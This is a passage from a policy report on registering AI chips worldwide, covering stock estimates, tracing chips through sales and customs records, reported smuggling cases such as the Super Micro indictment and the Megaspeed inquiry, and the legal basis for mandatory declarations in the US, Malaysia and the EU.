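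The three-to-six-year range is an assumption about a typical life, and it doesn't show much about how many chips fail early. A chip may also keep working after its first owner retires it, since somebody else may buy it. For each old model, a registrar would need a survival rate from the owners' maintenance and disposal records, and might reasonably start with the hyperscalers, which have the largest fleets.

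Chips also spend time in warehouses and on trucks. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Epoch AI notes that assembly and delivery take time, and that installation can take weeks or months more. If the assumed lag is right, 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. A register compiled only from data center reports would then have missed the other 4 million or so, a fifth of the stock. Neither figure includes unsold chips in Nvidia's inventory.

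The dataset leaves out some chips. Epoch AI thinks the designers it doesn't cover, such as Microsoft, Intel and Cerebras, probably account for less than 10 percent of world computing power. They also include Meta, which says it has deployed hundreds of thousands of its in-house chips. The Nvidia figures begin in 2022, leave out gaming cards, and count sales of the L40, a weaker data center chip, as zero. A legal definition that covers any chip an owner could use for AI would include all of these.

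### Owners without names and disputed counts

The five hyperscalers and China account for about 76 percent of the total. Most of the remaining 24 percent, or nearly 5 million H100e, is in a category called "Other". The most important owners in this category are probably the neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data center capacity, and there are at least dozens more. The category also includes ordinary businesses, research laboratories and government-backed projects to build national computing power. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the category, which is a problem for a registrar because small neoclouds are harder to find than a company like Microsoft.

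For some companies, the published figures conflict. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, but the research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000. Epoch AI points out that Meta never confirmed whether it met the plan. A company's announcement of future purchases is weak evidence of what it holds.

Estimates for Huawei differ more widely. The US Commerce Department put its 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips, while SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, projected about 805,000. Epoch AI uses 800,000 because SemiAnalysis gave far more detail, and suggests that the government may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI's interval for the 800,000 chips, 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, reflects uncertainty about their specifications and, to a lesser extent, their number. Such intervals depend on the analyst having chosen the right source. If the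 Commerce Department's figure is correct for all of Huawei's production, the true total is far below the bottom of the interval.

### Counting clusters and data centers instead

Another way to measure the stock is to start from the data centers that house the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) compiles public data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. Each entry describes an actual system, which is closer to what a register needs than a share of Nvidia's revenue. But such a dataset misses clusters that nobody has announced or written about. According to *Epoch AI*, a news brief by Tech Jack Solutions, Epoch AI estimates in its own documentation that its databases cover 10 to 20 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance.

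Satellite images and building permits help identify sites whose owners have disclosed little. Epoch AI's data center project used them to cover 26 percent of world computing capacity as of March 31, 2026, or 5.2 million of the 20.2 million H100e. By September, it covered an estimated 44 percent across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A government with its own satellites and the power to demand electricity records could presumably do better.

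Researchers have concentrated on the largest sites, so the remaining ones will be harder to identify. A few racks in a rented hall look like any other tenant's equipment. Estimates for known sites are also imprecise. Epoch AI generally gives its data center figures an 80 percent interval of a factor of 1.5 in either direction, so the interval for a site with an estimated 100,000 chips would run from about 67,000 to 150,000.

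A registrar can learn more by using the two methods together. The sales total is a rough upper limit on the chips that could exist, apart from uncounted types, and the data center total is a rough lower limit on those that have been found. In March 2026 the two totals differed by 15 million H100e.

### How far a regulator can rely on the numbers

The estimates are good enough for a government to plan a register and decide which owners to contact first. By these estimates, the register would need room for tens of millions of entries, and five American companies could declare most of the world's computing power.

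Checking the replies is harder. The interval for Google's TPUs at the end of 2025 is 1.4 million H100e wide, so Google could leave out several hundred thousand H100e and still report a total within it. Those chips could fill hundreds of data centers, each at the 758 H100e limit in the US rule of November 2026. A mismatch also wouldn't prove cheating. If Amazon had declared its 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026, a regulator relying on the best public estimate would have suspected it of hiding 1.1 million more.

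Regulators also can't use these figures to locate a particular chip. Company accounts contain no serial numbers, and Epoch AI's ownership data doesn't cover which countries the chips are in. American hyperscalers often build abroad, so a chip known to belong to Microsoft could be in any of several countries. The data center project estimates how many chips are at an address but doesn't identify individual chips. To find a particular chip, a regulator has to start from the records of its sale.

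## Tracing chips through sales records, resale and smuggling

A regulator can start tracing AI chips at a small number of companies. Of the chips in Epoch AI's count of sales since 2022, Nvidia designed about 48 percent, and Google and Amazon together designed about 40 percent. TSMC makes the chips for all three, so it must have made nearly nine tenths of the total. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in each package.

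The next stage is less concentrated. Super Micro, Dell, Gigabyte and Asus are only some of the companies that build Nvidia's chips into servers, and nobody has a full list of the distributors and resellers who buy from them. A government could get production figures from a handful of firms, but it would need records from far more to follow each chip to its current owner.

### The records at each stage

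| Who holds the records | What they contain | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Wafers made and shipped for each customer | Buyers of the finished chips |
| Memory makers | Memory stacks sold to each customer | The chip that each stack went into |
| Chip designers | Serial numbers, invoices, warranty claims, support requests | Most buyers after the first |
| Server makers | Serial numbers of servers and racks, customers, delivery dates | Most buyers after the first |
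| Distributors and resellers | Invoices, customers' written promises | Often the serial numbers |
| Customs offices | Declared contents, value, sender and recipient | Usually the serial numbers |
| Lenders | Equipment pledged for a loan, sometimes with serial numbers | Anything bought without a loan |

The memory makers' records provide a check on production. An H100 has five stacks of memory, so dividing the number of stacks sold for H100s by five gives an upper limit on how many H100s exist.

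Warranty and support records can show where a chip went after its first sale, because a customer who wants a repair usually has to give a serial number and an address. The chip's designer may also send staff to large installations. A Chinese broker told reporters that his $120 million order was so large that Nvidia required a visit by its staff to check the installation, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). If his account is accurate, the visit probably left a service record.

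In a case from November 2026, Bloomberg reporters used a serial number to look up the manufacturer and model of an Nvidia rack. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had offered the rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million, and the lender's filings included the serial number. The reporters entered it in a public warranty database, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. It listed the manufacturer, Gigabyte of Taiwan, and a model name that matched the GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips. Shipping one to China without a US license is illegal.

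Gigabyte at first declined to say who had bought the rack. Three days later, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, the company announced that it had matched the serial numbers to shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte didn't name the customer and said it didn't know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. The shipments to Malaysia had an export license, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026).

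So the public trail runs from the factory to one unnamed buyer, then breaks off until the rack appears in Shanghai. Investigators with the power to demand Gigabyte's sales records could learn the buyer's name, but they would still have to find out what that buyer did with the rack. Another company at the same site, Shanghai Kezhan, had listed 32 servers with H200 chips in its loan papers. Their model names pointed to Gigabyte, but the reporters could not trace them in the same way because the papers gave no serial numbers.

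### Adding up the records

An investigator who has collected the records for one chip model can test whether they account for all the chips:

*unexplained remainder = chips made − stock in hand − documented deliveries − certified scrap*

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Item | Chips |
|---|---|
| Chips made | 1,000,000 |
| Stock in hand at the designer, server makers and distributors | −100,000 |
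| Documented deliveries to final users | −810,000 |
| Certified scrap | −20,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | 70,000 |

The investigator must count each chip once, under its latest status. If a customer bought a chip in 2023 and scrapped it in 2025, the chip belongs only under scrap. Also counting it as a delivery would make the remainder one chip too small and hide a missing chip.

Many of the 70,000 chips in the remainder may have failed and gone to a recycler without a certificate, rather than being smuggled. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that about 5 percent of Nvidia's A100s fail each year in heavy use. At that rate, about 90,000 of the 900,000 chips that left the warehouses in the example would fail within two years. If owners obtained certificates for only 20,000 of those,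 the other 70,000 would explain the entire remainder.

However, the 5 percent figure is a guess. The manufacturer's specification for the A100 implies a failure rate of 0.92 percent a year. The researchers multiplied this by about five because processors in one supercomputer had failed roughly five times as often as their specification implied. If the manufacturer's figure is right, fewer than 17,000 chips would have failed in the two years, and uncertified scrap would explain little of the remainder. Failure records from large data centers would therefore help the investigator as much as another batch of invoices.

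Any error in the production figure also carries over in full to the remainder. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a bookkeeping error that had added around 1 million H100e, or about 5 percent, to the total in its ownership data. The error was larger than Epoch's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled to China through 2025. A worldwide balance based on public estimates could not detect smuggling on that scale. To get a useful result, an investigator would need actual production counts from TSMC and the designers, and would have to calculate the balance separately for each chip model.

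Forged documents are a worse problem. If a smuggler persuades the server maker that a front company is the final user, the chips count as documented deliveries and disappear from the remainder. The CNAS working paper proposed random inspections of listed chips, which would test those entries. It gives this formula for the number required:

*inspections = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)*

Here S is the number of chips on the list, N is the number of missing chips that inspectors want to be able to detect, and p is the chance of finding at least one of them. If 8,100 of the 810,000 documented deliveries in the example (1 percent) are false, about 229 random inspections would give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 810 are false, it would take about 2,300 inspections.

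The owner of a selected chip would have to mail it at short notice to a US government office in the region, where staff would check its identity and look for tampering. CNAS estimated that such a program would cost about $11 million a year, a small sum compared with the value of the chips. The estimate depends on inspectors being able to recognize a fake.

### Where the trail breaks

Each time a distributor or reseller sells a chip, a different company makes the record, often in a different country. Gigabyte says it requires customers to promise in writing not to divert servers. Such a promise may help in court after a server is diverted, but Gigabyte can't use it to locate the server.

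Smugglers deliberately lengthen the chain of sales. Chinese chip sellers told journalists that they work with several distributors, buy through overseas shell companies and relabel shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). A shell company exists mainly on paper, but its invoices and bank transfers may be genuine, so the first sale can look legitimate to an investigator even if it is the first step in a smuggling scheme.

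Customs entries can be misleading too. In May 2025, Shanghai Kezhan received an $11 million shipment flown from Malaysia to Shanghai. The customs document described the goods as "storage chassis", the housings for storage equipment, but the product code was for computing servers. At $264,108 each, the goods cost far too much for empty housings and were in the price range of servers with Nvidia's Hopper chips, though the price alone doesn't prove what was in the boxes. Comparing product codes and prices could have picked out this shipment, which a search of the descriptions would have missed.

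Resale in small lots splits the sales record further. In a case that now involves five people and six companies, Singapore prosecutors have charged a Chinese citizen, Shi Bingzhe, over 917 servers that two companies bought from a local firm, Aperia International. The companies bought them in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, or about 22 servers at a time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Prosecutors allege that the buyers had reason to believe the servers were linked to criminal activity by Aperia. The manufacturer's records might show the sale to Aperia but none of the 41 resales.

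Second-hand sales will become more common as owners replace their early chips. By then the warranty may have expired, leaving the new owner with no reason to contact the manufacturer, and the first owner may have gone out of business.

When chips are leased, every record may be accurate and still leave out the user. For example, the Chinese technology company Alibaba rents computing power from a neocloud, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates, published in April 2026, exclude such rentals because US controls generally permitted them at the time. Under a finance lease, the leasing company may legally own a server it has never seen, so a register that asks only for the owner could give the wrong address.

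### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and senior vice president of the servers' manufacturer, which news reports identify as Super Micro. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The following account comes from the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* and consists of allegations.

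Liaw and Chang allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", order the servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer assembled many of them in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before they went on to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives supplied false documents that named Company-1 as the final user.

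Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in this way in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often describe the entire $2.5 billion as smuggled, but prosecutors give a figure only for that part. According to Epoch AI, the prosecutors also say in the indictment that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went to China.

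The manufacturer audited its customer, but prosecutors say the defendants prepared by filling warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas of the servers. When the Commerce Department planned its own inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial number stickers and put them on the replicas. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

An inspector who compared those stickers with the sales records could have found a match for every server. The Commerce Department's inspectors would have needed to open the machines, or switch them on and read the chips' identities. Any declaration that officials check by counting boxes has the same weakness.

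Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang has not appeared in court.

Super Micro is not a defendant, says it is cooperating with the investigation, and has cut ties with all three men. In August 2026, after an independent review, the company said its current senior management had not known about the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

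### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based neocloud, is under criminal investigation in the United States, but the authorities had disclosed no charges against it by mid-November 2026, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Alice Huang founded the company in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

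Bloomberg's figures on Megaspeed amount to a real version of the balance above. By November 2025 the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia cataloged servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to some 86,000:

*136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000*

The gap doesn't show where the other 50,000 were. Some could have been in storage or on their way to a data center when Nvidia took its inventory. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its internal review had found no evidence of diversion. Megaspeed said the same month that there was no evidence of illegal transfers and that it complied with all export rules. Under Epoch AI's model, anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 could have gone to China.

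According to a timeline published by the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department, Commerce opened the inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

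Nvidia's decision apparently did not stop the supply. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the date Nvidia says it cut the company off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Trade records that Reuters reviewed list Gigabyte's server unit among the suppliers of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary between 2024 and 2026. Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Even if a chip designer refuses to deal with a company, manufacturers and distributors may already have the servers and decide for themselves whom to sell them to.

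In late November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, so US companies now need a license to sell it technology such as AI chips (Engadget, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*). The Malaysian trade ministry is investigating whether a local subsidiary sent any of its imported hardware abroad. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country.

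The Shanghai data center where Bloomberg found the Gigabyte rack also has ties to Megaspeed, which showed investors a picture of the project in 2024 when describing its largest data center. Shanghai Shuoyao, which owns the rack, says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and that their cooperation is limited and commercial. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware to the site.

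Megaspeed announced on November 12 that it had hired a US law firm to count its processors, but it has not said how many it owns. Given the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, a total alone would be weak evidence. Serial numbers read from working chips would be much better evidence, and investigators could match them against Nvidia's and the server makers' records.

### Estimates of smuggling to China

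In its 2023 working paper, CNAS guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or perhaps a few thousand. Two years later it published a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. For the same report, CNAS found 132 offers of controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The quantities that sellers claimed to have in stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

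The table gives medians and 90 percent intervals from a comparison by Epoch AI. The CNAS figures in it differ slightly from the rounded ones CNAS published. The combined row adds a 2025 estimate by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, to the CNAS figure for 2024.

| Estimate | Period | Physical chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
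| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| CNAS and ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips, which is probably ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is lower, because many of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each of which counts as more than one H100.

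Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways. One starts from alleged cases of diversion outside China, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 of this and Megaspeed for 111,000, so nearly nine tenths of the evidence comes from two cases that no court has tried. The model counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. With the midpoints of those ranges, a simplified version of the calculation is:

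*141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000 ≈ 191,000 H100e*

Epoch AI then takes off about 20 percent for inaccurate reports, which leaves 153,000. Finally, it divides by the share of smuggling that journalists and investigators have detected. Its central assumption is 25 percent:

*153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 612,000 H100e*

The full model gives a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. In the simplified version, a detection rate of 80 percent gives 191,000 and a rate of 10 percent gives 1.53 million, so varying this one assumption covers almost the entire interval. Nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch AI based its assumed rate partly on estimates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trade, because investigators who catch a repeat offender also discover the earlier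 shipments. By November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, but that number doesn't show how many smugglers they missed.

Epoch AI's other method starts from sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is legal. It multiplies the estimated number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the estimated number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for chips that never pass through a broker. The result is higher and even less certain, with a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

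Some evidence for the second method comes from a Financial Times investigation, which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls in 2025, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

Averaging the two methods' estimates gives the combined median of about 660,000. The combined interval is narrower than either original interval, but Epoch AI says this is partly an effect of the averaging. Several smugglers also appear in both sets of cases, so the methods share some evidence. This makes their rough agreement weaker evidence for the estimate than it would be if their sources were separate.

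Customs statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At about $31,000 per chip, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 100,000 chips. The gap makes estimates of a few thousand smuggled chips hard to believe, although trade figures can differ for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port, and not every server contains AI chips.

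How much these chips matter depends on what the inventory is for. By Epoch AI's median estimate, they provide roughly 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, so a registrar interested only in the global total could almost ignore them. But they also provide about a third of China's AI computing power, so a US official negotiating with Beijing would have to count them.

### Chips made in China

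Western governments can trace Nvidia's chips because Nvidia, TSMC and the major server makers answer to authorities in the United States, Taiwan and other cooperating countries. Companies that answer to Beijing hold most of the production and sales records for Chinese chips. When a Chinese data center buys processors from Huawei, the chips may never cross a border, so there may be no foreign customs record either.

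Some of Huawei's chips were fabricated outside China. CNAS reported in 2025 that TSMC and SMIC, China's main foundry, had made chips for Huawei's Ascend line, and that TSMC was under investigation for its part. TSMC's records could show how many it made, but not where Huawei installed them or which ones still work. For chips made by SMIC, a Western investigator doesn't even know how many were made, which is one reason the estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four.

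If the highest estimate is right, the chips Huawei made in that year alone had nearly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China by the end of that year, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Huawei's chips have so far mattered less than one would expect from their number. Of 22 notable models that CNAS counted as developed exclusively in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. That share could grow quickly if Nvidia's chips become harder to get, and a complete record of Nvidia's sales would not show the growth. No Western authority can demand serial numbers and customer lists from Huawei and SMIC, though the Chinese government could.

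## Requiring owners to declare their chips under domestic law

A government that cannot trace a chip through sales records can order whoever has it now to report it. A law sets a date, and everyone whose holdings exceed a reporting threshold on that date must send the registrar a list of their chips, with serial numbers, addresses and the legal owner. The registrar compares the lists with sales records, asks about any differences and penalizes people who lie or don't reply.

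The duty to declare chips has to arise from possession rather than from a sale or export, so the registrar needs a legal power to demand reports from people who hold no license from it and have broken no rule. Because a dishonest owner can still ignore the order, Scher and colleagues combine mandatory reporting with police work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

### The US cluster-reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

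President Biden's order of October 2023 is the only US attempt to require owners to declare installed chips. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster. The order relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president steer industry for national defense. The act also lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, a power the president had delegated to Commerce, which delegated it to BIS.

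BIS used the power once. On January 26, 2024, it sent a mandatory survey to companies that it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, very powerful models. In September 2024 it proposed to make the reporting permanent, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have covered clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and links faster than 300 gigabits per second. BIS did not specify the precision of the arithmetic. With 8-bit numbers the limit works out as:

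*10²⁰ ÷ 1,978 trillion ≈ 50,600 H100s*

With 16-bit numbers it is about 101,000. Even the lower figure is 67 times the limit in the US rule of November 2026. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork.

A company with something to report would have emailed BIS every quarter and included its plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and 14 days to correct any incomplete answer. A company that no longer had anything to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

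The draft rule had a gap for old chips. The order covered anyone who possessed a cluster, but the text of the rule covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. A company that had finished its cluster in 2023 could have argued that it was no longer doing any of these things. BIS probably didn't intend this, because its explanation of the rule includes companies that "have developed" large clusters, but a company's lawyers would have relied on the text of the rule. BIS also listed the topics its questions had to address, all of which concerned AI models. The order required owners to report each cluster's location and total computing power, but neither document required serial numbers, so at best BIS would have had a list of the largest sites.

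In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, criticized the use of computing thresholds (Omaar, 2024). President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS issued a final rule, so the quarterly reports never began.

### What the Defense Production Act still allows

The revocation removed the president's instruction to BIS but left the DPA as it was. A president who wanted a list of clusters could issue a new order and have BIS send out another survey within months. BIS still surveys industry. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that the bureau would survey about 500 manufacturers on 3D printing for defense. The DPA also forbids the government to publish respondents' answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense.

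The act is a weak basis for a permanent register because most of it expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists the exceptions, and the information power is not among them. The expiring provisions lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress then extended them to January 2026 and again to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In early September the president signed a stopgap law that funds the government until December 11, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A draft of that law from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) also extended the DPA to December 11, so the power to demand chip reports is probably days from expiring again.

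A House bill would extend the act to 2031. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but in mid-August the Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate. The bill would also amend the act's provisions on information and penalties. The current maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine, about a third of the price of one H100, or a year in prison.

Opponents could also challenge the requirement's purpose. The DPA allows the government to collect information for studies of what American industry can supply. BIS argued in 2024 that it needed to know who had the hardware for powerful models because makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and security software were coming to depend on such models. That is a plausible reason for a survey but a less convincing one for a permanent list meant to police the owners, and since June 2024 federal courts no longer defer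 to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) already complains that presidents of both parties have turned the act into a general-purpose tool by stretching the meaning of national defense.

The Energy Information Administration, which collects US energy statistics, lost a similar dispute in early 2024. It had ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use under an emergency procedure that skipped the usual public comment. An industry group and a mining company sued in Texas, and a judge blocked the survey within days. The agency withdrew it and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. Owners of large computing sites are evidently willing to sue over a reporting requirement, and they can win if the agency skips the usual procedure.

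### What a new statute would have to contain

Convergence Analysis thought a president could create a chip register by executive order. It also thought BIS could register new chips by dealing with two or three companies, since Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market for chips sold to others. But hundreds or thousands of holders would have to declare old chips, which makes the case for a statute with its own budget much stronger.

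The main provisions would follow from the problems above:

- a duty on anyone who possesses chips above the limit on a fixed date, however and whenever they got them
- a matching duty on data center operators to name the tenants whose machines they house, so that the registrar has two reports to compare
- serial numbers, model, address and legal owner for every chip, with an update after each sale, move or scrapping
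- authority for the registrar to change the limit without a new law
- a fine for each undeclared chip, set as a share of its value
- secrecy for the lists, and criminal penalties for officials who leak them

A fine based on the chips' value would be a much stronger deterrent. An owner who hides 1,000 H100s worth $28 million has little to fear from a $10,000 fine, but a fine of 50 percent of their value would be $14 million.

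### Compensation, searches and compelled disclosure

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. Supporters of a register can argue that requiring owners to declare their chips is not a taking, because they keep the chips and can go on using them. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court even let the government ban the sale of lawfully acquired eagle feathers without compensating the owners, because they could still keep the feathers.

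A company's list of chips and sites may be a trade secret, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Court held that the government can owe compensation if it discloses a secret it promised to protect. The secrecy provision would therefore protect the Treasury from such claims as well as protecting the owners. A law that forced owners to hand over their chips would have to pay for them, since the Court held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that raisins claimed by the government counted as taken property. The DPA originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes.

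Inspections raise Fourth Amendment problems. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a city law that let police read hotel guest registers on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to object before a neutral official. It recognized an exception for closely regulated businesses but named only four: liquor, guns, mining and car scrapyards. Supporters of chip inspections could argue that AI data centers are dangerous enough to join the list. Opponents currently have the stronger argument, since data centers grew up with little federal regulation. A registrar who gets a warrant or gives the owner time to object avoids the dispute, but loses some of the surprise that makes an inspection useful.

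Owners who bought smuggled chips could also refuse to declare them by invoking the right against self-incrimination. This objection succeeded in *Haynes v. United States* (1968), when a man charged with having an unregistered sawed-off shotgun argued that registering it would have meant confessing to a crime. Congress rewrote the law so that prosecutors could not use a registration against the person who filed it, and the Supreme Court upheld the new version in 1971. A chip statute would need to give individuals the same protection. Companies, which own nearly all AI chips, have no right against self-incrimination.

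Owners might object that the law compels them to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. The government has usually won when it asks for plain commercial facts. For example, in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a rule requiring banks to report large cash transactions. But in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it stopped California from collecting the names of charities' major donors, partly because the state hardly used the names and had let some leak. Lists of hardware reveal much less about anyone's beliefs than lists of donors do. Still, opponents would have a good case against a registrar that collected everything, used little of it and leaked some.

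### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia is the most advanced test of a disclosure duty written for AI hardware. On November 12, 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that a planned law would require data centers to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. He also wanted to know each site's location, its operator and the large cloud companies behind it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Of 117 approved data center projects, 55 had begun operating. Johari said that some parties had rented space in local data centers, imported chips and then exported them again. Six days later he said that Malaysia had yet to receive evidence of tenants doing this in breach of US rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

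It is unclear how far the duty will apply to chips already installed. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), an account of the same announcement, reports that the government is only considering a law and that the companies expected to disclose are applicants planning new data centers. A count of imports also misses chips imported before the count starts. If the duty begins in 2027 and applies only to later imports, a site that imported 5,000 chips in 2024 would not have to report them.

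The government hopes to use power figures as a check. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption to catch AI* explains why these figures can't give a chip count. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, but neither necessarily draws its rated power, and processors, memory, networking and cooling use an unknown share of the total. Even if inspectors knew that a site's AI chips were drawing 10 megawatts at full power, the site could hold about 14,300 H100s or 10,000 B200s, and the B200s would together have nearly twice the computing power. However, a site that reported 10,000 chips and used almost no electricity would warrant an inspection. Johari has not said whether owners must give models and serial numbers, or whether anyone will inspect the sites.

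Malaysia also doesn't know who should receive the form. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on December 1, as reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked Washington for a list of the importers so that officials could enter them in a public registry and watch for reexports. Malaysia had had rules on the export and transit of powerful US-origin chips since July 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), but evidently did not get a list of importers from them. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the same newspaper that the immediate priority should be a secure, confidential way to report. A public registry of chip holders would be unlikely to reassure companies bound by confidentiality agreements.

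### Data center reporting in Europe and China

The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation already require data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report every year. The reports cover the owner, operator, location, energy and water use, and a general measure of server capacity. Data centers do not have to count their AI chips, and sites used only for defense or civil protection are exempt.

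An H100 and its share of the server need about 1.25 kilowatts, so 500 kilowatts would power about 400 H100s. That threshold is lower than the 758 H100s in the US rule of 2026. It also applies to ordinary servers, so the list includes many sites with no AI chips. European regulators could turn the list into a first draft of a chip register by also asking which chip models each site has and how many. They would still miss 15 servers of eight H100s each in a small rented hall, because those servers would need only about 150 kilowatts.

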